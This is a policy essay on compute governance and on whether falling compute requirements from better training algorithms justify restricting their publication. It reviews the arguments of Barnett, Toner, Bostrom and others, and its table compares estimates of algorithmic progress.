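# Falling Compute Requirements and the Case for Banning Publication of AI Algorithms

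## Background on compute, algorithms and publication

AI models like those behind today's chatbots get their abilities from training, in which a developer runs an enormous amount of arithmetic over a huge amount of data. This gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that it can write, translate or program. The arithmetic needs specialised chips, and several governments now use those chips to supervise the most powerful systems. But researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less arithmetic, and many publish what they find. If the amount needed for a dangerous system fell far enough, someone could build one with too few chips for any authority to notice. Some writers on AI policy therefore conclude that states should restrict or ban publication of such methods.

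### Training, inference and FLOP

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms, and computing power ("compute") as the three technical inputs to an AI system. An algorithm here is the code that defines the model's architecture and learning procedure.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. A slow cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

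Developers use compute on this scale because it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's error on its training task falls as compute, data and model size grow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable systems doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold over thirteen years. The chips' performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. Scaling laws predict a model's general error well but are much less reliable for predicting when it will acquire a particular skill, which matters for safety policy.

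Inference means running a trained model to compute an output from an input, such as a question. Sastry and colleagues suggest that running a single copy of a frontier model may take only a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. But a popular service runs many copies at once, and its total inference compute becomes comparable to the compute used for training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and development. Small users are harder to regulate because nobody can reliably find every computer running a copied model. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on use alone would not protect against the most severe risks, and that governments also need some oversight of development.

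The final training run accounts for only part of the cost of developing a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated its share of R&D compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. A competitor who learns which ideas work could skip much of that search, and Denain and Wu list publications among the ways a competitor could learn this. The size of this saving is unknown, because the estimates cover only three companies and Z.ai's share is closer to OpenAI's than to MiniMax's. A published method can reduce both the compute a later developer needs for the final run and the number of failed experiments, but the FLOP figures in policy debates often cover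 only the final run.

### How a better algorithm saves compute

Suppose that a model of a certain ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Real training runs reach only part of the peak (Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35%), and 25% is a reasonable middle value. The time on the chips is then:

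chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

For 10²⁵ FLOP, this comes to about 11.2 million chip-hours. Suppose someone finds a training method that produces an equally capable model with a quarter of the operations.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 11.2 million | 2.8 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $22 million | $5.6 million |
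| Chips needed to finish in 47 days | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Power drawn by those chips | about 13 megawatts | about 3 megawatts |

The chips are the same in both columns. The compute requirement, meaning the training compute needed to reach a stated level of ability with the best methods the developer has, has fallen by a factor of four. (The power figures use Sastry and colleagues' 10.2 kilowatts for a system of eight H100s, and leave out cooling and networking.)

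A developer who already owns 10,000 chips would probably keep all of them running and train a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. Algorithmic progress therefore reduces the compute needed for existing abilities and also makes new ones possible. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues treat the future of chip-based control as largely dependent on these two effects. If the most capable models of the day are the dangerous ones, and extra compute keeps producing better models, then the dangerous models will stay with a few large developers whom governments can watch. But if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, every improvement in method enlarges the group that can build them.

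Some systems already fall outside that group of large projects. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Heim and colleagues think compute governance, which means controlling AI through chips and their use, is a poor tool for specialised models of this size because it would also restrict many harmless ones.

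### Why governments look to chips

Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on four properties of AI chips. The first is that large installations are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the biggest data centres need permits, a grid connection and a site the size of several football fields. A state could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what the chips are computing.

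Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can refuse it to others, and while one customer is using its capacity nobody else can. Sellers can keep chips from particular users only to the extent that they know where the chips end up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

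AI chips are comparatively easy to count. They come in known models with measurable speeds, so analysts can convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2 million H100-equivalents for Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI, in the third quarter of 2026. Very few firms make the hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

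Algorithms are nearly the opposite of compute. Sastry and colleagues rate them low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two properties. An inventor can keep a method private, but once a paper is online anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. This "copy problem" is the main reason for governing chips instead of algorithms. It also means that any restriction on an algorithm has to take effect before its first release.

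In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI and would rely heavily on chip controls to enforce it. But they warn that algorithmic progress may greatly reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires, and that the usefulness of chips for control "is not guaranteed in the future".

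### Compute thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives cases above that value more scrutiny than cases below it. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, used 10²⁶ FLOP for reporting duties, and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Governments would rather regulate by what a model can do, but according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), people often learn that only after training or even after release. Training compute is a stand-in that a regulator can know in advance.

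Above some thresholds a developer must report or obtain a licence, and above others the activity is illegal. The treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) set the threshold for prohibition anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A regime can also set a hardware threshold, which determines the smallest cluster it monitors. One of the proposals would start monitoring at 16 H100s. Under the worked example's assumptions, a cluster of that size would need about 80 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 20 years to train an equivalent model with the method that needs a quarter of the compute. That is still far too slow to be useful, but further improvements in algorithms would shorten the time on the same cluster.

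A fixed threshold goes out of date for the same reason. A model that was right at the European threshold falls well below it when trained with the new method. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the power to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission already does. But a lower threshold covers more developers. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP because it could burden smaller firms. He said the leading models use roughly a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Someone worried about falling compute requirements may therefore prefer slowing the fall to repeatedly lowering thresholds.

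Enforcement of compute thresholds is weak even at today's levels. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the executive order set up an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. Regulators also cannot verify whether anyone has avoided the threshold by splitting up a training run or by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs.

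### Publication bans and three neighbouring measures

People who discuss limits on AI research often confuse four measures that have quite different effects. To compare them, we can return to the fourfold better method and suppose that a researcher at an AI company is about to discover it.

If the law banned only publication, a researcher could finish her work and her employer could train models with it, but she could not describe it to outsiders. A ban on the research itself would stop her from starting. Barnett and Scher raise this possibility separately from limits on publishing, and mention rules, funding and social norms as ways to discourage work on algorithmic efficiency. Laws could go further and prohibit building certain systems at all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports on one such bill, from Representative Greg Casar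 and Senator Bernie Sanders, to outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

A ban on releasing model weights applies to the finished model. Anyone who downloads open weights gets the trained ability without paying for the training, and needs chips only for inference, but may learn little about how the model was trained. A company can release its weights without publishing its method, or the reverse, so a rule about one does not restrict the other. Open-weight models are also close behind the best private models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at four months in the first part of 2026.

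Security against theft protects information that a company already wants to keep secret. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in November 2026 for "strong security to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets", according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He listed it alongside export controls on chips, and it doesn't require restricting what people may choose to publish. Barnett and Scher observe that companies increasingly leave their algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons. A publication ban would therefore change little for the most secretive companies, and would probably have more effect on universities and on companies that choose to publish.

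### What counts as publication, and as a hazard

Journal articles are a small part of how machine-learning researchers share methods. Researchers also post preprints, which are manuscripts put online before peer review, and release code that others can run the same day. Conference talks and university lectures can convey the same ideas in less detail. A restriction on journal articles alone would leave all these routes open, but covering every route would mean restricting university teaching. Here, "publication restriction" means any rule that delays the release of research in any of these forms, requires edits to it, limits access to it or, in the strictest case, bans its release.

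The underlying worry is usually described as an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. He separates data hazards, where specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. Training code is closer to a data hazard, while the bare news that a fourfold saving is possible is closer to an idea hazard and could prompt a well-equipped laboratory to search for the method even if the paper never appeared.

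Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which someone increases a risk just by pointing to information that is already public. Clumsy suppression can have this effect, because an adversary who notices that a government is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. An official list of forbidden topics in algorithm research could therefore help adversaries decide what to study.

Bostrom's discussion of military research is relevant to the choice between banning publication and banning research. When a country invents a better weapon, its enemies may get the information through spies or leaks, even if nobody publishes it. Bostrom argues that a country far ahead of its rivals can sometimes be safer if it develops new weapons more slowly. By the same reasoning, someone who expects AI methods to leak anyway has more reason to restrict the research than the papers.

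Calling something an information hazard does not show that anyone should suppress it. Bostrom lists possible harms but deliberately leaves open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. That comparison is especially hard for efficiency research, because a better training method does not describe a weapon and reduces the compute needed to train medical models as well as dangerous ones.

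The proposal to ban publication raises two questions. The first is whether a fall in the compute requirement could ever justify a ban on publishing the methods that cause it, given what else the ban would stop. The second is how far the requirement would have to fall, and how close it would have to come to what an unmonitored cluster can do, before a ban should begin. Someone may answer yes to the first question and still believe that this point is decades away, or that it has already passed and a ban would come too late.

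## The argument for restricting publication, premise by premise

The case for restricting publication combines five claims:

1. Some AI capability is dangerous enough that most actors should not have it.
2. Control of hardware is the main workable barrier between those actors and the capability.
3. Algorithmic progress will remove that barrier, because it will let people train such a system on hardware that no authority monitors.
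4. Publication contributes substantially to the algorithmic progress that reaches those actors.
5. Restricting publication would slow this progress, at a cost smaller than the harm it averts.

Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and so is most of premise 2, although deciding what is "workable" involves a judgement about how much surveillance a society should accept. Premises 1 and 5 mix facts with values. The number of people a system could help someone kill is a factual matter, though very hard to estimate. Deciding how large that risk must be before a state withholds a useful technology requires a value judgement, as does weighing lost research against a lower chance of catastrophe.

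The comparison in premise 5 is between a restriction and doing nothing. A restriction could be better than doing nothing and still be a mistake if a less burdensome measure would prevent the same harm. Much of the dispute is about two possible alternatives: preparing defences before a capability spreads, and monitoring smaller groups of chips.

### From a falling ceiling to a ban on publication

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called on governments to shut down all large training runs and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the cap "over the coming years" to compensate for more efficient training. This influential early proposal would not slow the development of better algorithms.

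Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later proposed restricting algorithms as well. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests making it illegal to publish certain AI research, or using export controls to require a licence for sharing it. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve frontier algorithms, and they expect most of them to obey the law. They call the proposals first drafts. They also want to prevent superintelligence for decades, which they think requires stopping almost all AI research and development. Someone who rejects that wider halt needs a separate reason to support limiting publication.

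The fear that a cheap technology could overwhelm ordinary government is older. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered "easy nukes", which anyone could make from household objects by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

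Bostrom then supposes that the United States tries to protect the secret by banning nuclear physics research outside secure government laboratories. He expects the ban to fail. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Students forced out of closed physics departments would guess the reason. An opponent of the ban might publish in protest, laboratory staff would accidentally reveal information, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves.

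The thought experiment therefore supports premise 1 but counts against premise 5, since it describes a restriction that demands great sacrifices and doesn't work. Restriction is somewhat more promising for training methods than for Szilard's secret, because a government could publicly explain why it was restricting efficiency research without revealing any method. The compute requirement also falls through many separate improvements, so a single leak would reveal only some of them, whereas one sentence would be enough to reveal how to make the easy bomb. A restriction that didn't prevent every leak might still cause a delay, which has some value if people use the time.

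### Barnett's "closing window"

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the argument about hardware. Barnett asks whether governments could still halt AI development if they later decided that they should, and he lists fifteen developments that could remove this option. He does not call for a halt now. The regime he has in mind would prohibit training above a compute threshold and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. It would also restrict research that undermines the threshold.

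Barnett calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can directly cause catastrophic harm, if it can substantially help someone develop a system that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. He wants to prevent the training of such systems because containing them afterwards is much harder. They need far fewer chips to run than to train, and a developer might be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone.

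As training becomes more efficient, governments have to keep lowering the threshold, and developers can build a dangerous model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett considers the extreme case of a single consumer GPU, the sort of chip sold for video games. If one were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible. He makes this scenario conditional on algorithmic progress continuing unabated and gives no date for it.

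He also rates each development by how easily governments could reverse it. Continued algorithmic progress is "almost impossible" to reverse, while losing track of existing chips is only "difficult", since a state with enough political support could still search for them. He argues for acting early partly because these developments are hard to reverse, and partly because nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much. Nobody knows before training a system what it will be able to do, either, so governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

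Barnett makes five recommendations: track existing AI chips, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, track AI capabilities, and pursue diplomacy, especially between the United States and China. He doesn't recommend a publication ban today, but he thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He leaves the scope of those restrictions open.

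Barnett's case has a gap here, because none of his immediate measures restrict algorithms, even though he rates algorithmic progress as harder to undo than the spread of chips. This is probably because he chose policies that would preserve the option of restraint while imposing "relatively small costs today", and tracking chips interferes with fewer people's work than restricting research does. But if governments wait for a crisis before restricting research, they will have lost whatever delay an earlier restriction could have brought about. Barnett himself lists continued publication on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate clusters, as one sign that the window is closing.

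### Is any AI capability dangerous enough?

Premise 1 depends on how much harm a single incident would do and how easy it would be to cause. Bostrom illustrates this with a semi-skilled team of five people working for a year. If such a team could make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive the spread of the technology, but a single team could devastate civilisation if it made a pathogen that killed billions after one release. He would count civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's population died or if world GDP fell by more than half for over a decade.

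Bostrom's argument also requires that some people be willing to cause such destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. This is hard to dispute, and he notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He leaves open whether any technology will give groups like these enough power, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none will.

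The strongest candidate for a dangerous AI capability is help with biological weapons. A forum post, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, points out that Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily on anthrax but failed to realise that it was growing a harmless vaccine strain. A competent adviser would have caught the mistake, and an AI model could become capable of giving that advice. In early 2025 OpenAI described its models as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But an attacker needs more than advice, and states can also control laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The capability is dangerous enough to take seriously, but how dangerous it is depends on how well those controls work.

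Barnett's definition covers much more than weapons, because it includes systems that substantially help to develop dangerous successors. This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy but harder to apply. AI companies already use models to write code, and somebody has to decide when such help becomes "substantial". Barnett treats existing systems as outside the definition but offers no test for the next ones. If the threshold is low, a model not much better than today's could qualify, and large companies could already obtain the compute it requires. If the threshold is high, the first dangerous system might need far more compute than anyone has yet used, and small clusters would be a more distant concern.

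Some authors worry more about AI systems escaping human control than about people misusing them. For them, premise 1 is too weak, because nobody should have such a system, including the largest developers. Restricting publication could keep small groups from building one but would leave large companies free to do so with their own unpublished methods. Preventing loss of control therefore requires limits on those companies as well.

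### How far does hardware control go?

Premise 2 is most convincing for the largest training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a data centre hidden inside a mountain, such as the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in the United States, whose diesel generators could probably power about 10,000 of the most advanced AI chips. During a long training run, those chips would use roughly one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would use twenty. They conclude that states could find every relevant site as long as a leading system takes more than 100,000 chips to train. This argument doesn't apply to a cluster that can run on an ordinary office's electricity supply.

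Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium and propose keeping them away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their other two proposed controls are protecting model weights from theft and having AI companies build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

The uranium comparison is useful but breaks down on enforcement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* observes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asks what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with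 enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner separates "frontier targets", policies aimed at whatever systems are most advanced at the time, from "fixed-capability targets", policies aimed at a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Chip controls suit frontier targets because the leading developers will keep needing enormous clusters, but the controls work only for a while against a fixed capability. She describes export controls as useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement.

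Open weights are another gap in hardware control, one that better training algorithms did not create. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best private models by only a few months. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model, once released or stolen, could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Restrictions on training methods would not stop people from using it. A publication restriction therefore makes sense as protection against small groups only if governments also prevent the release and theft of dangerous weights.

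Hardware is therefore the main barrier to training a frontier model, but a weaker barrier to having a particular dangerous capability. Running a large training project also takes talented engineers. Published methods and code reduce the skill needed too, which chip counts don't measure.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Even if algorithmic progress removes the hardware barrier for small groups, they will probably not be the first to reach a new capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. An actor spends an amount of money *i* on training compute, the price of hardware converts this into a number of operations, and the quality of the algorithms converts the operations into performance *p*. In the notation of the longer 2023 version by Pilz and colleagues:

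p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ stands for hardware price performance and fₐ for algorithmic efficiency. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Every actor, including those who already spend the most, also gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP, and that three developers have enough compute for 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so none of them can train it at first. Each tenfold improvement in algorithms then allows one more developer to train it, starting with the largest. After the third improvement, when the smallest developer can train it, the largest can train a model that would have needed 10²⁹ FLOP with the original methods, a hundred times what the dangerous model originally required.

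The time between the first and last of these events is a period of warning. If budgets stay constant and everyone uses the same methods, its length is:

years of warning = log(large budget ÷ small budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in the compute requirement)

If a large company can use a thousand times as much compute as a small group, and the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, the group reaches that capability about five years after the company. If it falls tenfold each year, the gap is three years. These rates are illustrative, but they show that faster algorithmic progress shortens the warning time, even though it also helps the leaders.

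Several of the model's assumptions may make the gap between large and smaller companies look too narrow or too wide. Large companies have increased their spending faster than smaller ones and keep some of their best methods private, so the real gap may be wider. But releasing the weights of a dangerous model closes the gap at once. The warning period also starts only when someone recognises the danger, and Pilz and colleagues note that some capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. They recommend that governments require leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find.

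### Using the interval to adapt

Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and argues that policy against misuse should centre on it. Once the leading models show what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, governments and companies have limited time to prepare. They could prepare for hacking by training the operators of power grids and other critical systems, building the newest models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery from large attacks. To defend against biological attack, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and develop vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

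Leading developers have an advantage in using AI for defence because they have better models than the attackers and can run many more copies. Pilz and colleagues warn that this advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Once the leaders reach the ceiling, everybody else can catch up in performance, although the leaders can still run more copies. Companies may also lack a commercial reason to build defences, and some defences require access to private networks or communications.

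Toner is less opposed to publication restrictions than her title suggests. She supports "limited, targeted nonproliferation" that delays the spread of a capability and so lengthens the buffer, and she approves of the lag between private frontier models and open equivalents. She objects to trying to prevent access indefinitely, which she thinks would be ineffective and damaging to freedom. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to measures that modify AI capabilities.

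A restriction on publishing training methods could provide such a delay. If, in the earlier example, it cut the small group's yearly improvement from fourfold to twofold while the company's own research continued, the group would arrive about ten years after the company instead of five. This is the most favourable case for a restriction, because it assumes the group depends heavily on published work and cannot easily replace it. For the delay to help, somebody must also use the extra years well.

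### When attack outruns defence

For some capabilities, a period of warning may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an AI model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. Defenders have to protect whole populations against agents they may not have seen before, while an attacker needs only one that works.

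*How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* makes the same point through the history of encryption. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 for each of its code-breaking machines, and for decades high costs helped governments keep control of the technology. Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but consumers did not have enough computing power to run it until the early 1990s. By the end of that decade, governments had lost control of encryption. Few people regret this, because encryption mostly protects those who use it. The post contends that if cheaper computers had instead made codes easier to break, the researchers who published their methods would have done terrible damage.

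The comparison shows that losing control of an algorithm can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the algorithm favours attack, but it doesn't show which to expect from AI. A general-purpose training method can be used for both attack and defence, and its inventor may be unable to tell which it will help more.

Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to limit the development and spread of a capability if it clearly favours attackers, and they mention moratoria on specific research areas. They want states to prepare the necessary powers in advance because it is hard to predict which capabilities will favour attackers. This supports premise 5 more strongly for research tied to a particular danger than for efficiency research in general, where a ban would also hold back many harmless systems.

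The value of a temporary restriction also depends on whether a defence is possible. A five-year delay could be extremely valuable if a defence takes ten years to build, but if no defence will ever be possible, the delay only postpones the harm and the restriction would have to last indefinitely. Bostrom describes a world in that position as permanently vulnerable. He considers a general halt to technological development unrealistic and disastrous in itself, which leaves far more intensive policing and effective global governance. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several threats arrived within a few years, or if the danger came from AI systems smarter than people.

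### Lower thresholds and smaller clusters

Governments could also leave publication unrestricted and adjust their controls as algorithms improve. The simpler adjustment is to lower the compute threshold, as Yudkowsky's moving ceiling would. This works as long as developers train on hardware that the authorities monitor. A lower ceiling also prohibits more harmless models, because it limits the number of operations regardless of their purpose. The regulator also needs to know how far the compute requirement has fallen, and published research is one way to find out.

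If dangerous training could take place on unmonitored clusters, the authorities would have to monitor smaller ones. Barnett suggests ways to make this less intrusive. Governments could restrict small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres, where monitoring is easier. Governments could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to combine them for a large training run. Internet providers could look for the traffic that such runs produce, though a skilled developer might disguise it.

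Monitoring smaller clusters has a limit, however, because each extension of the rules covers more people and gains only a fixed amount of time. Suppose a regime already covers every cluster of 16 or more H100s, and the compute requirement falls fourfold a year. Extending the rules to every single H100 would compensate for only two years of algorithmic progress. After that, inspectors would have to deal with consumer chips, which are much more numerous and which people own for many other reasons.

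Slower algorithmic progress would make each of these adjustments last longer. If the requirement fell twofold a year instead of fourfold, the same extension to single chips would compensate for four years. This is the best argument for adding a publication restriction to hardware controls, though it doesn't support replacing them. Less burdensome adjustments are still available today, since a cluster of 16 H100s would need decades to perform 10²⁵ operations. The case for restriction becomes stronger as that time shrinks, provided that published work is what allows small groups to catch up.

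## How fast compute requirements are falling

Most of the examples so far use a fourfold yearly fall in the compute requirement. Barnett notes that published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold, and the difference compounds each year. After three years, a threefold yearly fall would cut the requirement by a factor of 27, and a sixtyfold fall by a factor of 216,000.

### How researchers estimate the rate

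The cleanest way to measure algorithmic progress would be to train many models with one year's methods and many with a later year's, then compare the compute each set needed to reach the same result. This is very expensive at the model sizes that matter for policy, so most researchers use models that others have already trained. For each model, they need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a test score.

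The simplest approach is to pick a score and find the cheapest model that had reached it by each date. The rate is the slope of a line through these record-holders. The alternative is to fit an equation to all the models at once, for example:

score = constant + k × log₁₀(training compute) + b × years

Here, a tenfold increase in compute adds k points, and a year of better methods adds b points with the same compute. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of 10^(b/k) each year. If k is 10 and b is 5, the yearly fall is 10^0.5, or about 3.2-fold.

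The equation is hard to fit because developers increased their compute and improved their methods over the same years, so the data do not clearly show which of the two raised the scores. A small error in k also changes the answer a lot, because k is in the exponent.

The estimated rate also depends on the score that models must reach. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an early study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Better methods would have looked less important if the target had been easier, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. With a harder target, early models might have needed an almost unlimited amount, and better methods would have seemed to explain nearly all the progress.

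### Four estimates for language models

The standard historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well each predicted the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and in another standard collection of English. They began with a known scaling law, in which a model's error L depends on its number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

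L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that Ho and colleagues fit to data. They then assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two increases together give the yearly saving in compute. The researchers tested around 90 versions of the equation on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version implies that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

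The study covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers refine the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The interval may also be too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a later calculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

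In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on one scale. They combined benchmarks because a single one is useful for only a year or two: early models fail nearly every question, and later ones answer nearly all of them. Models that had taken several of the tests were used to link the rest. To find how much compute alone contributes, they looked at three generations of Llama, Meta's family of models. Models within a generation share the same data and methods and differ mainly in compute.

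Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, but it depends heavily on which Llama models they use. The first generation gives a fivefold fall, the second fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. The full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. They distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The value of k for the whole industry is based on twelve models from one company.

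*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. Scher describes this short analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as quick and possibly mistaken. He measured catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. He took an index that averages ten benchmarks, divided it into levels five points apart, and for each level drew a line through the models that reached it with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median line shows a sixteenfold fall each year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose himself, gives 57-fold, which he rounds to sixty.

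As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. That is equivalent to a fall of about fortyfold a year. But the individual trend lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some are based on only two models. Scher forecast a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between twofold and two-hundredfold.

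Epoch AI's essay reviews these studies. Its author, who helped write the 2024 paper, gives a personal best guess that compute requirements are falling tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his figure might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute requirement | Uncertainty |
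|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3-fold (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, leading models, distilled models excluded | 6-fold | 1 to 50-fold |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model at each benchmark level, 2023–2025, distilled models included | 16-fold (median) or about 60-fold (weighted average) | Forecast of 20-fold, 2 to 200-fold (80%) |
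| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement based on earlier studies, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50-fold (80%) |

### Why the estimates differ

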